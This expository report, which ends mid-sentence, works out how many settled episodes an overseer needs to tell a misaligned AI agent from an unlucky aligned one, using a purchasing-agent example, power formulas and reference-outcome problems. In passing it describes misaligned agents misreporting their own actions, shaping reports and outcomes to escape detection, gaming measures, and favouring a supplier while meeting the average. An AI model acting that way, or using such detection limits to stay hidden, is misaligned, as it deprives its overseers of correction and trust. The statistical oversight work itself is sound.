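# How many episodes, and how much time, it takes to tell a misaligned AI agent from an unlucky aligned one

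## The problem and the statistics it needs

An AI agent is a software system that carries out multi-step tasks for a person or an organisation, its principal. It may negotiate purchases, trade securities or run a research project, while an overseer monitors its work on the principal's behalf. If the results are bad, the agent may be misaligned, meaning that it pursues something other than what its principal wants, or it may be aligned but unlucky, for example because suppliers were stubborn or the market turned. One bad quarter is not enough to tell which. More results will eventually separate the two explanations. The number of results and months needed can be calculated, and it is often discouragingly large.

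An agent's policy is the rule that turns situations into actions, and here it means the agent's behaviour as a whole. An aligned policy pursues what the principal wants, though its outcomes still vary by chance. A misaligned policy pursues something else and, in the cases studied here, yields worse outcomes on average. An episode is one complete task whose outcome someone can score, such as one contract or one trade. By these definitions, a single outcome is neither aligned nor misaligned, and only the distribution of outcomes over many episodes can tell the policies apart. Duffey (2026) takes the same view in *Admissibility Alignment*, a single-author preprint, and evaluates a policy by the average, the spread and the worst cases of its outcomes. Duffey simulates those outcomes, whereas the overseer in this report has to wait for real ones.

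This report is about shifts in outcomes that accumulate over many episodes. If an agent wires the company's money to a stranger, that one act is enough to show it is misaligned, and no statistics are needed. Paul Christiano's essay *low stakes alignment* makes this distinction. It calls a situation low-stakes if only average behaviour matters over periods much longer than it takes to gather new data and retrain the system. The harm can still be large, because things may get worse in "a thousand tiny pieces", none of which the people in charge understand. In Christiano's formula, the total loss compared with an aligned model should be at most on the order of ρk√T, where T is the number of decisions, ρ bounds the loss from a single decision, and k is the latency, the number of decisions made before training can take account of a given one. Doubling k therefore doubles the tolerated loss.

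### Why outcomes serve as evidence

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that people are mostly bad at the obvious alternative, which is to read what the agent did. Agents produce intermediate steps faster than anyone can meaningfully review them, and overseers who must approve one prompt after another stop paying attention. Experienced programmers take shortcuts, such as trusting that the agent's stated plan describes what it will do. Some agents also give misleading accounts of their own behaviour. This is a position paper, but *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) likewise starts from the problem that users may be unable to follow everything an agent does on a long task, yet remain responsible for it. It proposes picking out the consequential decisions and organising the evidence on them for review, which should help where a competent reader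 can recognise a bad decision on sight.

Often a reader cannot tell from a transcript whether an agent acted well. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) describe "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which lack clear criteria of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Their concern is alignment research, but a milder form of the problem occurs in ordinary business. For example, a purchasing agent might accept a price 3% above the lowest offer in return for faster delivery. The full transcript of the negotiation would be compatible with either a shrewd decision or an unjustified concession to the supplier.

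Economists studied this problem long before there were AI agents. In *Repeated Principal-Agent Games with Discounting* (Radner, 1985), the principal sees only whether the agent succeeds or fails, which depends partly on luck, and not the agent's action or the information behind it. The principal pays the agent the same amount whatever happens for R periods, then compares the number of successes with a quota. The quota is the number that proper effort would yield on average, minus a margin of error. An agent that falls short enters a penalty phase. The margin has to grow faster than √R, because the chance variation in the total grows like √R and an honest agent would otherwise keep failing. It also has to grow more slowly than R, so that the slack per period shrinks toward zero. If proper effort succeeds half the time, chance moves the total by about 5 successes in 100 periods (5%) and by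 about 50 in 10,000 (0.5%). More generally, a longer series of observations permits more accurate inferences about behaviour that nobody can observe (Holmstrom, 1999).

Radner's agent decides how hard to work, and the review is meant to deter it from slacking. The overseer of an AI agent has a task closer to the one in *Friend or Foe* (2025), an economic model in which the human designer does not know whether the AI is aligned or misaligned. The misaligned type in that model wants to hurt the designer and shapes its reports to escape detection, and the paper looks for ways to limit the damage rather than ways to test the AI. A misaligned agent whose results fall short by a steady amount is easier to catch, so estimates of how long that takes are optimistic for an agent that manages its own record.

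People can fail to notice their own steady losses. In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, let agents buy and sell the real belongings of 69 employees in four parallel markets. In two of the markets, each participant had an even chance of being represented by a weaker model. Comparing sales of the same items across 782 transactions, Anthropic estimated that the stronger model paid $2.45 less as a buyer and got $2.68 more as a seller, where the mean price was $20.05. These were completed deals, which are not a random sample of attempts. The participants did not notice the difference. They rated the fairness of deals by the two models at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale, and of the 28 people who had each model once, 11 preferred the bundle they got from the weaker one. The gap came from capability rather than misalignment, but the cause hardly matters for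 the statistics. A loss of about 12% per item was invisible to people with a handful of deals each but showed up when Anthropic pooled hundreds.

There is a serious case against relying on outcomes. *The spectrum* (2022), from Ought, a research organisation that worked on AI for reasoning, recommends supervising the process instead, by checking that each step is the right kind of step. For long-range tasks such as policy or multi-year forecasting, gathering outcome data is "somewhere between expensive and impossible", and a capable system may learn to game whatever measure the overseer uses. Bowkis and colleagues add that nobody can safely deploy an advanced AI where it could do serious harm just to see whether it does. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, notes that an agent may complete a task while taking unnecessary risks that the usual success measures do not penalise.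 Outcome testing therefore suits work where a failed episode is tolerable and the score captures what the principal cares about. Plenty of commercial work roughly meets both conditions, and the remaining problems there are noisy outcomes and the wait for them.

The settlement delay (D) is the time between the end of an episode's actions and the moment its outcome becomes known. The episode is pending until then and settled afterwards. A long delay postpones the first evidence and lets a misaligned agent keep acting in the meantime, so pending episodes accumulate. It also leaves more time for events unrelated to the agent to affect the result. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* describes the harm from long-running agents as delayed and difficult to attribute, and the delay is part of the reason attribution is difficult.

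### The purchasing agent

From here on, this report uses one invented example with fixed numbers. A company has an AI agent that negotiates 10 purchase contracts a week. The outcome of each contract is the saving against a reference price, as a percentage of that price. The company learns the outcome 13 weeks after signing, once its accounts include all deliveries, returns, surcharges and rebates. The arrangement is plausible. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025) reports that Walmart uses AI to negotiate replenishment terms for frequently purchased, low-margin items without human approval.

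In our example, an aligned agent saves 6% on average, on contracts worth $50,000 each. Individual savings vary widely around that average, and the standard deviation measures how widely. Four contracts with savings of 20%, 8%, 4% and −8% (on the last, the company overpaid) have an average saving of 6%. They differ from that average by 14, 2, −2 and −14 percentage points. The squares of those differences average 100, so the standard deviation is the square root of 100, or 10 percentage points. We use that value throughout the example.

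The effect size (δ) is the average shortfall per episode, measured in standard deviations of the outcome. Each contract is an episode, and δ is 0.1 for a misaligned version of the agent. This equals one percentage point, because the misaligned agent saves 5% on average and the aligned one saves 6%. The company loses $500 on an average contract and $260,000 over a year of 520 contracts, which is large enough to be worth detecting. When the first contract settles, the agent has already signed about 130 others, and if it is misaligned, the expected loss on those is $65,000.

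### What a test can get wrong

A statistical test begins with a null hypothesis, a claim that is kept unless the data would be too improbable if it were true. Here the null hypothesis is that the agent is aligned and its savings average 6%, and the alternative is that it is misaligned and they average 5%. The overseer fixes a threshold in advance and rejects the null hypothesis if the observed average saving falls below it. The test is one-sided, so unusually high savings, such as 9%, don't lead to rejection.

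Such a test can fail in two ways. It can reject an aligned agent, which happens with a probability called the false alarm rate (α). The overseer in the example accepts 5%, so a firm that tested twenty aligned agents would wrongly reject one on average. The share of rejected agents that are aligned is a different quantity, which also depends on how common misalignment is. The test can also pass a misaligned agent, which is a missed detection. Power is the probability that the test rejects a misaligned agent, for a stated effect size. The overseer wants 80% power against a shortfall of 0.1 standard deviations, so the test would miss two in ten such agents on average.

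With a fixed number of contracts, reducing one error increases the other. A higher threshold catches more misaligned agents but also wrongly flags more aligned ones. Reducing both errors requires more data or less noisy data.

Tests with low statistical power are common in AI safety, even where data are easy to collect. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates how often each of eight standard sets of test prompts would detect the difference between a model that gives unsafe answers 1% of the time and one that does so 0.5% of the time. The power ranges from 14.9%, for a set of 250 prompts, to 59.3%, for a set of 2,100. Reaching 80% power in a one-sided test at the 5% level takes about 3,679 prompts per model. A laboratory can send more prompts, but the purchasing overseer gets only ten contracts a week and waits a quarter to learn how each one turned out.

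### Why twenty contracts settle nothing

Suppose that each agent's savings follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), one with a mean of 6% and the other with a mean of 5%, and both with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The two curves share 96% of their area. Someone who saw one contract and had to guess which agent had signed it would be right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip. Outcomes with frequent extremes don't fit a normal distribution and need other methods.

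An average over several contracts varies less by chance than a single contract's result, because good and bad luck partly cancel. The standard error measures how much the average varies by chance from one batch of contracts to the next. For independent contracts, it equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of contracts. The average of 20 contracts has a standard error of 10/√20, or about 2.2 points, which is more than twice the one-point gap the overseer is trying to detect.

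Suppose the first twenty contracts have settled with an average saving of 4%, a third below what an aligned agent should deliver. Even an aligned agent would average 4% or less in 19% of such batches, compared with 33% for the misaligned agent. If an aligned and a misaligned agent each negotiated twenty comparable contracts, the misaligned one would have the higher average saving 38% of the time.

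The thresholds in the next table keep the false alarm rate at 5%. The last column gives the power against the misaligned agent.

| Settled contracts | Standard error (points) | Reject if average saving is below | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | −10.4% | 6% |
| 20 | 2.2 | 2.3% | 12% |
| 100 | 1.0 | 4.4% | 26% |

A test that ignored the data and rejected one agent in twenty at random would have a power of 5%. One contract raises the power to 6%, and twenty contracts raise it to 12%. The agent signs those twenty in two weeks, but the last of them settles only in week 15, when the agent has already signed another 130. With a hundred contracts, in week 23, the standard error equals the gap, but the test still misses about three in four misaligned agents. The overseer asked for a power of 80%, which takes more than 600 contracts.

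## Describing how an aligned agent's outcomes would look

The thresholds above assumed that an aligned agent saves 6% on average, but the overseer needs a basis for that number. "The agent is aligned" is a claim about what the agent pursues, which invoices don't record, so the overseer can test it only by translating it into a claim about outcomes, such as "on these contracts, the average saving is at least 6%". The translated claim doesn't capture everything in the original. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) calls two hypotheses about a model's alignment behaviourally equivalent under an evaluation if they lead to the same distribution of observable data. No number of contracts can separate two such hypotheses, so the overseer can't detect a misaligned agent that produces the same distribution of savings as an aligned one.

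### Where reference outcomes come from

The overseer uses reference outcomes, which are a record or model, to learn how an aligned agent's outcomes would be distributed on the same tasks. The company's own purchasing records are the obvious starting point. An overseer who uses them assumes that the human buyers pursued the company's interest, that an aligned AI agent would do about as well as those buyers, and that the contracts and the market haven't changed.

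Records of past outcomes go out of date. *Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system* (Matheny, Normand and colleagues, 2011) reports that 30-day mortality after coronary bypass surgery in Massachusetts fell from 2.17% in 2002 to 1.41% in 2006. A hospital with a death rate 50% above the state average in 2006 would still have roughly matched the 2002 average.

A purchasing market can also move against the agent. Suppose costs rise, so that even an aligned agent now saves only 5.5%, while the overseer still expects 6%. The test needs 619 contracts when the reference is exactly right, as the next section shows. With that many contracts, the overseer would now reject an aligned agent 34% of the time instead of 5%. With four times as many, that rises to 80%, because chance variation shrinks with more data while the half-point error in the reference stays the same.

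Medical researchers face this problem when they borrow control patients from earlier trials. *Selection Bias in Hybrid Randomized Controlled Trials using External Controls* (2025) simulated such borrowing when outcomes drift steadily over time. False alarms rose under every rule for choosing the past trials, including using all of them or picking at random. They rose more under rules that chose past trials by their results. An overseer who takes the company's best year as the standard is also choosing past data by its results.

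An earlier AI agent that the company trusts is often a closer match than a human buyer. *Alignment Monitoring* (2025) proposes comparing a model with a reference model, because a single monitored value may be hard to interpret on its own. But the overseer needs an independent reason to trust the earlier agent, because two agents with the same fault will have similar records. If the new agent is more capable, it should outperform the earlier one, so a misaligned agent could waste the whole improvement and still match the reference.

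The old agent's record also comes from an earlier period. *Treatment-control comparisons in platform trials including non-concurrent controls* (2024) addresses the same problem in platform trials, where new treatments join over time and share a control group. Control patients who enrolled before a treatment joined can bias the comparison if outcomes drift. The review *On the use of non-concurrent controls in platform trials* (2022) notes that a regression that models the drift can remove the bias if the drift is the same in all groups. To estimate the drift, the company would have to keep the old agent working on some contracts for a while.

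Simulated episodes, which Duffey uses, are cheap and their outcomes are known immediately, but they may be easier than real ones. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 language models play the customer in the same 165 airline and retail tasks, with the same agent serving them. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers, who tended to give all their details at the start and seldom objected to the agent's mistakes. An overseer who took 77.8% as the aligned level would find a 14-point shortfall in an aligned agent serving real people. Four models trained to imitate people produced success rates below 63.6%, which would hide a real shortfall. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), changing only the model that played the customer shifted the same agent's success rate by nearly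 9 percentage points. An overseer therefore needs a record of real episodes to check a simulator against.

The most reliable reference is a comparison group that works at the same time on tasks assigned at random. The company could randomly assign half its contracts to the agent and half to a trusted buyer. Both would face the same suppliers in the same weeks, so a price rise would lower both averages without changing the difference between them. In drug development, *The use of external controls* (Burger, Gerlinger and colleagues, 2022) reports that industry and regulators agree that outside data will not fully replace randomised trials as proof that a drug works.

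Even with randomisation, the comparison can still mislead. If the buyer can hand awkward contracts back to the agent, the two groups of contracts stop being comparable. If the agent bargains so harshly that suppliers raise their prices for the whole company, the buyer's savings fall too, so the gap between the buyer's savings and the agent's understates the damage. The buyer also has to be aligned, and randomisation can't ensure that.

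### Aligned agents differ in skill

So far we have assumed that every aligned agent has the same average outcome. Real aligned agents would differ in skill, just as honest buyers do, and a null hypothesis that ignores this can lead us to judge an aligned agent misaligned. A Dutch court made a similar mistake when it convicted the nurse Lucia de Berk of murdering patients. Judges exonerated her at a retrial in 2010. Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong (2010) reanalysed the figures in *Elementary Statistics on Trial (the case of Lucia de Berk)*. De Berk had worked 201 of 1,734 shifts and was present at 14 of the 27 medical incidents. If every nurse has the same chance of an incident on every shift, the probability of 14 or more is about 1 in 3.8 million. (The court's expert got 1 in 342 million, mainly by wrongly multiplying the probabilities from separate wards.) When the incident rate is allowed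 to vary among innocent nurses, the paper's calculation gives a probability of 1 in 49 for the same data.

They call the variation modest, but it seems larger than that. Under their assumption, in two thirds of randomly chosen pairs of nurses, one nurse's rate is at least twice the other's. Nobody had measured the real variation, so 1 in 49 is also partly a guess. But *Data selection and confounding in the court case of Lucia de Berk* (2007) addresses the right question, which is whether her record falls within what can happen among nurses, rather than whether she was an average nurse.

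The overseer can allow for differences in skill with a composite null hypothesis, which covers a range of possibilities instead of a single one. The usual form is that the agent's mean outcome is at least the reference average minus a tolerance. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, work with losses, so their null hypothesis is that a model's average loss in use is no higher than its average loss on the reference data plus a tolerance set in advance. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses the same form.

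In the purchasing example, the stated level is 6%, with the tolerance already subtracted. The 5% false alarm rate then applies to an aligned agent that only just meets the standard. With 619 contracts, the test would reject a better agent averaging 6.5% only 0.2% of the time. It would reject a clumsier but still aligned agent averaging 5.7% about 18% of the time, and almost certainly if the overseer watched long enough. So the stated level should be low enough to include the weakest aligned agent the company is willing to keep. Setting it lower than that makes the test longer. A level of 5.5% would halve the distance to the misaligned agent's 5%, and the test would need about 2,474 contracts instead of 619.

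An agent can also meet the required average while doing badly on some of its contracts. Suppose it saves 6.5% on nine-tenths of its contracts and 1.5% on the tenth that go to a favoured supplier. It averages exactly 6%, which meets the standard. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) formulates a stricter null hypothesis, under which every subgroup above a certain share of all cases must reach the required average score. Testing this hypothesis would eventually detect the shortfall on the favoured supplier's contracts. But each subgroup has fewer contracts than the whole, so a small shortfall spread evenly over all contracts would be harder to find by testing subgroups one at a time.

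### Adjusting for difficult tasks

Suppose half of the reference contracts were for office supplies, on which buyers saved 9%, and half were for machine parts, on which they saved 3%, so the average saving was 6%. If 80% of the agent's contracts are for machine parts, an aligned agent would average 0.2 × 9% + 0.8 × 3% = 4.2%. That is 1.8 points below the reference average, nearly twice the shortfall that misalignment causes in our example.

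To adjust for this, the overseer fits a model to the reference contracts that predicts the saving from features such as the type of goods, the size of the order and the number of competing suppliers. The overseer then scores each of the agent's contracts as its actual saving minus the predicted saving. The null hypothesis becomes that the average score is at least zero, or at least a threshold slightly below zero if there is a tolerance. If the model predicts savings of 3% on machine parts and 9% on office supplies, a 4% saving is one percentage point above the prediction for machine parts and five points below it for office supplies.

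Matheny and colleagues did this for the Massachusetts hospitals. They predicted each patient's risk of death from factors such as age and kidney failure, and refitted the model every month on the previous 11 months of data. Models built on the first two months were unstable, so a new kind of task needs some history before anyone can adjust for it. Refitting keeps the reference current, but if the agent's own contracts enter the data, a slow decline in its results will also lower the standard it is judged against.

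The model should use only features that the agent can't influence. If the agent chooses the supplier and the overseer adjusts for the supplier, an agent that steers business to an expensive one will look fine, because its savings are normal for that supplier. The adjustment will also miss features that nobody recorded, such as the fact that the company sends the agent the contracts that human buyers found hopeless. Adjusting the average also doesn't make two workloads equivalent in every respect. *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts*, which studies charts that track surgical results over time, finds that the mix of patients can significantly change the charts' false-alarm behaviour even after adjustment for risk.

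### The cost of an uncertain reference

The overseer usually estimates the reference average from a limited record, so it too contains good and bad luck. Let n be the number of agent episodes and m the number of reference episodes, all independent and with the same standard deviation σ. The variance of the estimated shortfall, which is the square of its standard error, is then

σ²(1/n + 1/m).

Watching the agent for longer shrinks only the first term. To reach 80% power in the purchasing example, 1/n + 1/m must be at most about 1/618.3, which gives the following numbers.

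| Reference contracts (m) | Agent contracts needed (n) |
|---|---|
| Reference known exactly | 619 |
| 10,000 | 659 |
| 2,000 | 895 |
| 1,237 | 1,237 |
| 1,000 | 1,620 |
| 500 | No number is enough |

With 500 reference contracts, 1/m alone is already too large. Even if the overseer watched the agent forever and learned its average exactly, the power would stop at 72%. The same limit appears in clinical trials. Hanada and Kojima (2026), in *Outcome-blinded sample size re-estimation for externally controlled single-arm trials using baseline covariates*, give the general formula

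n = σ² / (Δ²/z² − τ²),

where Δ is the difference to detect, τ² is the variance of the reference average, and z depends on the false alarm rate and the power (2.49 here). When the denominator is zero or negative, adding patients to the new trial cannot achieve the power. In our example, Δ²/z² is 0.162, and τ² is 100/500 = 0.2.

A changed task mix makes the reference less precise, even after a perfect adjustment for the change. In an illustration by Hanada and Kojima, 100 past patients fall evenly into two groups. The new trial needs 46 patients if they also split evenly, but 55 if 80% come from one group, because the estimate then depends heavily on 50 of the past patients. The effect is much larger when the reference is barely big enough. With 1,000 reference contracts split evenly between office supplies and machine parts, and a spread of 10 points within each type, an agent would need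 1,620 contracts if its own were split evenly, but about 3,900 if 80% were for machine parts.

Ignoring the uncertainty in the reference average raises the false alarm rate. If an overseer treats the average of 500 past contracts as exact and tests 619 agent contracts against it, the rate is about 14% instead of 5%. *The Poisson CUSUM Chart for Monitoring Small Counts* (Heidema, Stoepker and colleagues, 2026) cites a recommendation of at least 200 reference observations for such charts and finds that even 1,000 can be too few when events are rare. Podkopaev and Ramdas control false alarms by comparing the model's loss with a cautious upper bound on the reference loss, but their test takes longer to detect a real decline.

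The company can avoid the problem by setting a fixed standard, such as "the agent must save at least 6%". A fixed standard has no sampling error, so 619 contracts are enough. But the test then shows only whether the agent meets the standard, and someone still has to argue that an aligned agent would meet it.

Randomisation also makes the test slower. If the company splits its ten weekly contracts evenly between the agent and a trusted buyer, each gets five a week, and signing 1,237 apiece takes 247 weeks, or nearly five years. With an exact reference, the agent could sign all ten and finish in 62 weeks. The overseer has to choose between a slow, fair comparison and a faster one that may be biased. Most companies can probably do no better than a large, recent record with a good adjustment, perhaps alongside a small randomised group to check that the market hasn't moved.

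### Fixing the test in advance

Suspecting someone can change the data used to judge them. *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (Green, Gill and colleagues, 2022), a report for the Royal Statistical Society, describes an experiment in which forensic pathologists judged the same hypothetical autopsy findings with different background information. They were more likely to call a child's death a homicide if told that the child was black and in the care of the mother's boyfriend than if told that the child was white and in the care of a grandmother. It is disputed whether that was bias, but a pathologist who knows that a suspected killer was on duty may likewise classify more deaths as suspicious, and those deaths then count as evidence against the suspect. In de Berk's case, according to *Statistical issues in Serial Killer Nurse cases* (2021), several medical experts classified incidents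 as suspicious explicitly because she had been there.

An overseer who already distrusts the agent might bias a comparison of its contracts by excluding a large rebate as a fluke, or by starting in the month when results turned bad. Testing several measures and acting on the worst has a similar effect. If the overseer tests five independent measures at the 5% level, an aligned agent fails at least one of them 23% of the time. If poor results in the spring prompted the suspicion, the overseer should test it on later contracts, because the spring results aren't independent evidence for it.

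Before any outcomes arrive, the overseer should write down the reference record, the stated level, the features in the adjustment model, the rules for excluding contracts and the outcome measure. The outcome measure needs some thought. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) points out that operational metrics such as task completion show whether a system achieves its deployer's goals, which may differ from its users' goals. For example, a purchasing department might be satisfied with a 7% saving on parts that keep failing in the factory.

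Fixing the test in advance still leaves room to respond to events. Hanada and Kojima's procedure lets researchers refit the adjustment and revise the number of patients during the trial, as long as they use only what they knew about patients before treatment and never the new outcomes. The purchasing overseer can do the same, because the type and size of each contract are known at signing, 13 weeks before the saving. If contracts for machine parts are accumulating, the overseer can plan for a larger total before knowing how any of them turned out.

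## Choosing the smallest deviation worth detecting and counting the episodes

To work out how many contracts it needs, the overseer has to choose a false alarm rate, a power and an effect size, then put them into a short formula. The effect size matters most and is also the easiest to choose badly.

### The sample-size formula

Let N be the number of settled contracts and σ the standard deviation of the saving on a single contract. If the savings are independent, their average has a standard error of σ/√N.

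An aligned agent's average varies around 6%, and the overseer wants to reject such an agent only 5% of the time. A normal distribution has 5% of its area more than 1.645 standard errors below its mean, so the threshold must be 1.645 standard errors below 6%. Statisticians write the multiplier 1.645 as z_α.

The misaligned agent's average varies around a lower value, 6% minus δσ. To reject this agent 80% of the time, the overseer must set the threshold so that 80% of the agent's possible averages fall below it, which is 0.842 standard errors above the agent's mean. This second multiplier is z_β, where β is the 20% chance of a missed detection.

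Both conditions hold when the gap between the two means equals the sum of the two distances:

δσ = (z_α + z_β) × σ/√N.

The σ cancels, because δ is already in standard deviations. Solving for N gives

N = (z_α + z_β)²/δ².

In the purchasing example, z_α + z_β is 2.487 and its square is 6.18. Dividing by 0.1² gives 618.3, which rounds up to 619 contracts. As a check, the standard error with 619 contracts is 0.40 points, so the threshold is 0.66 points below 6% and 0.34 points above 5%, both of which give 5.34%.

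The same formula appears in *Are the data consistent with the assumed process mean?*, part of an engineering handbook from NIST, the US standards agency. In the handbook's example, detecting a shift of one standard deviation with 90% power takes 9 measurements, or 11 if the engineer has to estimate the standard deviation from the same measurements. With hundreds of contracts, estimating the standard deviation adds only one or two to the number needed. The formula requires a finite standard deviation, which some heavy-tailed outcomes lack.

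The next table applies the formula to agents with different degrees of misalignment. The last column assumes ten contracts a week and a 13-week settlement delay.

| Effect size (δ) | Misaligned agent's average saving | Loss per year | Contracts needed | Last outcome known in week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5.5% | $130,000 | 2,474 | 261 |
| 0.1 | 5% | $260,000 | 619 | 75 |
| 0.2 | 4% | $520,000 | 155 | 29 |
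| 0.5 | 1% | $1,300,000 | 25 | 16 |

Halving the effect size quadruples the number of contracts needed, while stricter error rates add far fewer. With δ at 0.1, cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% raises the number from 619 to 1,004, and raising the power to 90% instead takes 857. Doing both takes 1,302, still far fewer than the 2,474 needed to detect an agent half as harmful at the original error rates.

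Developers who compare AI agents with each other need the same kind of calculation. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times each on a benchmark of 500 programming tasks. An agent's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, even though nothing had changed between runs. At the typical level of noise, they calculate that detecting a 2-point difference between two agents takes about 9 full runs of each, and a 1-point difference takes 36, or 18,000 attempted tasks per agent. Their formula has an extra factor of 2 because both scores are noisy, whereas the purchasing overseer compares one noisy average with a fixed 6%.

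### When outcomes only succeed or fail

Some episodes are scored only as success or failure. Suppose the company records only whether each supplier delivers on time, and that suppliers are on time for 90% of an aligned agent's contracts and 88% of a misaligned agent's.

A success-or-failure outcome with failure rate p has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)). This is 0.300 for a failure rate of 10% and 0.325 for 12%. The two hypotheses now have different standard deviations, so σ no longer cancels. NIST's *Sample sizes required* gives the one-sided formula for this case:

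N = [(z_α√(p₀(1−p₀)) + z_β√(p₁(1−p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²,

where p₀ and p₁ are the failure rates of the aligned and the misaligned agent. With 10% and 12%, the result is about 1,471 contracts, which would take the agent almost three years to sign. An optional correction for the fact that failures come in whole numbers adds another 50.

The overseer should use a finer score than pass or fail if one exists. An overseer who recorded only whether each contract saved any money would see an aligned agent succeed 73% of the time and the misaligned one 69%. The test would then need about 1,070 contracts instead of 619, because a 1% saving would count the same as a 20% saving.

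Events that an aligned agent never causes are far more informative than events it sometimes causes. *Lower bounds for trace reconstruction* (2018), a mathematics paper, notes that telling a probability of ½ from ½ + δ takes on the order of 1/δ² observations, but telling 0 from δ takes only on the order of 1/δ. If an aligned agent never pays an invoice twice and a misaligned one does so on 2% of contracts, the misaligned agent has an 80% chance of making at least one double payment in 80 contracts. A single double payment would be conclusive, provided that aligned agents never make one.

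### Choosing the effect size from the harm

The overseer should start from the loss that would justify acting. A company that would replace the agent over a loss of $260,000 a year needs to detect a loss of $500 a contract, or 0.1 standard deviations, as in our example. A company that would tolerate losses up to $520,000 a year could choose 0.2 standard deviations and finish in 29 weeks.

Choosing an effect size to fit the number of episodes available can leave a harmful shortfall undetected. An overseer who wants an answer this year might choose 0.2 because 155 contracts are feasible, even though a loss of $260,000 would matter. The test would then catch an agent with an effect size of 0.1 only 34% of the time. If the agent passed, the company might wrongly conclude that there was no harmful shortfall.

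Cost creates the same temptation in laboratory testing. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) estimates that detecting a 10-point drop in an agent's success rate takes about 100 trials per scenario. With 50 scenarios and $5 to $15 per complex run, each check costs $25,000 to $75,000. Detecting a 2-point drop would take roughly 25 times as many trials. In robotics, *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) surveyed 13 recent papers on robot-control models and found that 10 to 20 attempts per condition was most common. Detecting a 5-point difference in success rates would take 600 to 1,500 matched attempts for each combination of model and object.

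Sometimes the number of episodes really is fixed. The overseer can then solve the formula for δ, which gives the minimum detectable effect:

δ = (z_α + z_β)/√N.

With a year's 520 contracts, the smallest deviation that can be reliably detected is 0.109, or about $545 per contract. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this calculation for deciding whether an evaluation is worth running. Researchers have often skipped it. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card et al., 2020) found that on the three smallest test sets in GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, the average claimed improvement was well below the smallest one that the test set could reliably detect.

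Subtle faults may also be smaller than an overseer would guess. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) looked for factors that influence language models' decisions but don't appear in the reasoning the models give. The biases it found shifted decisions by 1.5 to 6.0 percentage points, with an average of 3.4. The final stage of testing used 766 to 2,500 pairs of inputs, and the smallest biases came from experiments with larger samples or less strict thresholds. Even smaller biases may well have gone undetected, so 1.5 points isn't a lower limit on the size of a hidden fault.

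### Why early results exaggerate the effect

An overseer usually starts to worry because of bad results, but those results can exaggerate the effect size. In the example, the misaligned agent's true shortfall is one point, but bad luck added another point in the first twenty contracts, which averaged 4%. An overseer who took the effect size from those contracts would put it at two points, or 0.2 standard deviations, and wrongly conclude that 155 contracts will be enough.

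The error tends to exaggerate the shortfall. Suppose the overseer investigates only agents whose first twenty contracts average 4% or less. The misaligned agents investigated average 2.5% on those contracts, so their shortfall appears to be 3.5 points instead of 1. A test designed to detect a 3.5-point shortfall would use 52 contracts and have only an 18% chance of detecting the real one. Aligned agents that meet the same condition do almost as badly, averaging 2.8%. The condition selects unlucky agents of both kinds, so the size of the apparent shortfall is weak evidence of which kind the overseer has.

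*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) proposes a version of this procedure for studies in which people choose the better of two AI answers. Researchers collect a pilot sample of 30 to 100 judgments, estimate the margin of preference, and calculate from it how many judgments they need in total. In Lee's example, 28 of 50 judges prefer one model, a margin of 6 points over an even split, which implies about 731 judgments. But the standard error of that margin is 7 points. If the true margin is 3 points, the study needs about 2,900 judgments, and if it is 12 points, fewer than 200. Lee's pilot isn't triggered by bad results, so it could overestimate or underestimate the margin, but 50 judgments are still too few to plan from.

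*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) takes a more sensible approach, fixing the effect size before any results are in and using a pilot only to estimate the variance. A few dozen episodes can give a usable estimate of how widely outcomes vary, even when they provide almost no information about a small difference in the average.

A test with low power exaggerates the shortfalls it detects, even if the overseer chose the number of contracts in advance. With 155 contracts, the test rejects an agent only if its average is at least 1.32 points below 6%. So when the test rejects an agent whose true shortfall is one point, the observed shortfall is at least 32% too large.

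### Information per episode

A cleverer analysis of the same savings might need fewer contracts, but only down to a limit that depends on how much evidence each contract contains.

For any saving, the overseer can calculate the ratio of its probability under a misaligned agent to its probability under an aligned one. A misaligned agent is about 1.5% more likely than an aligned one to save 4% on a contract, about 14% more likely to lose 8%, and about 13% less likely to save 20%. The logarithm of this ratio measures the evidence from one contract, and the logarithms from independent contracts add up.

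The information per episode is the average of this logarithm when the agent is misaligned, also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the misaligned and aligned outcome distributions. If both distributions are normal with the same standard deviation, the logarithm is δy − δ²/2, where y is a contract's shortfall below the aligned average, in standard deviations. A misaligned agent's y averages δ, so the information is δ² − δ²/2 = δ²/2. In our example that is 0.005 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The evidence from one contract has a standard deviation of 0.1 nats, twenty times its average, so a single contract is weak evidence.

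Two inequalities turn this quantity into a minimum number of contracts. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), a paper about human annotators, states both. The first is Le Cam's lemma. The two errors of any test, the false alarm rate and the probability of a missed detection, must add up to at least 1 minus the total variation distance. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that an aligned and a misaligned agent produce the same event, such as "the average is below 5.3%". The second is the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, which limits the distance in terms of the information. Together they imply that

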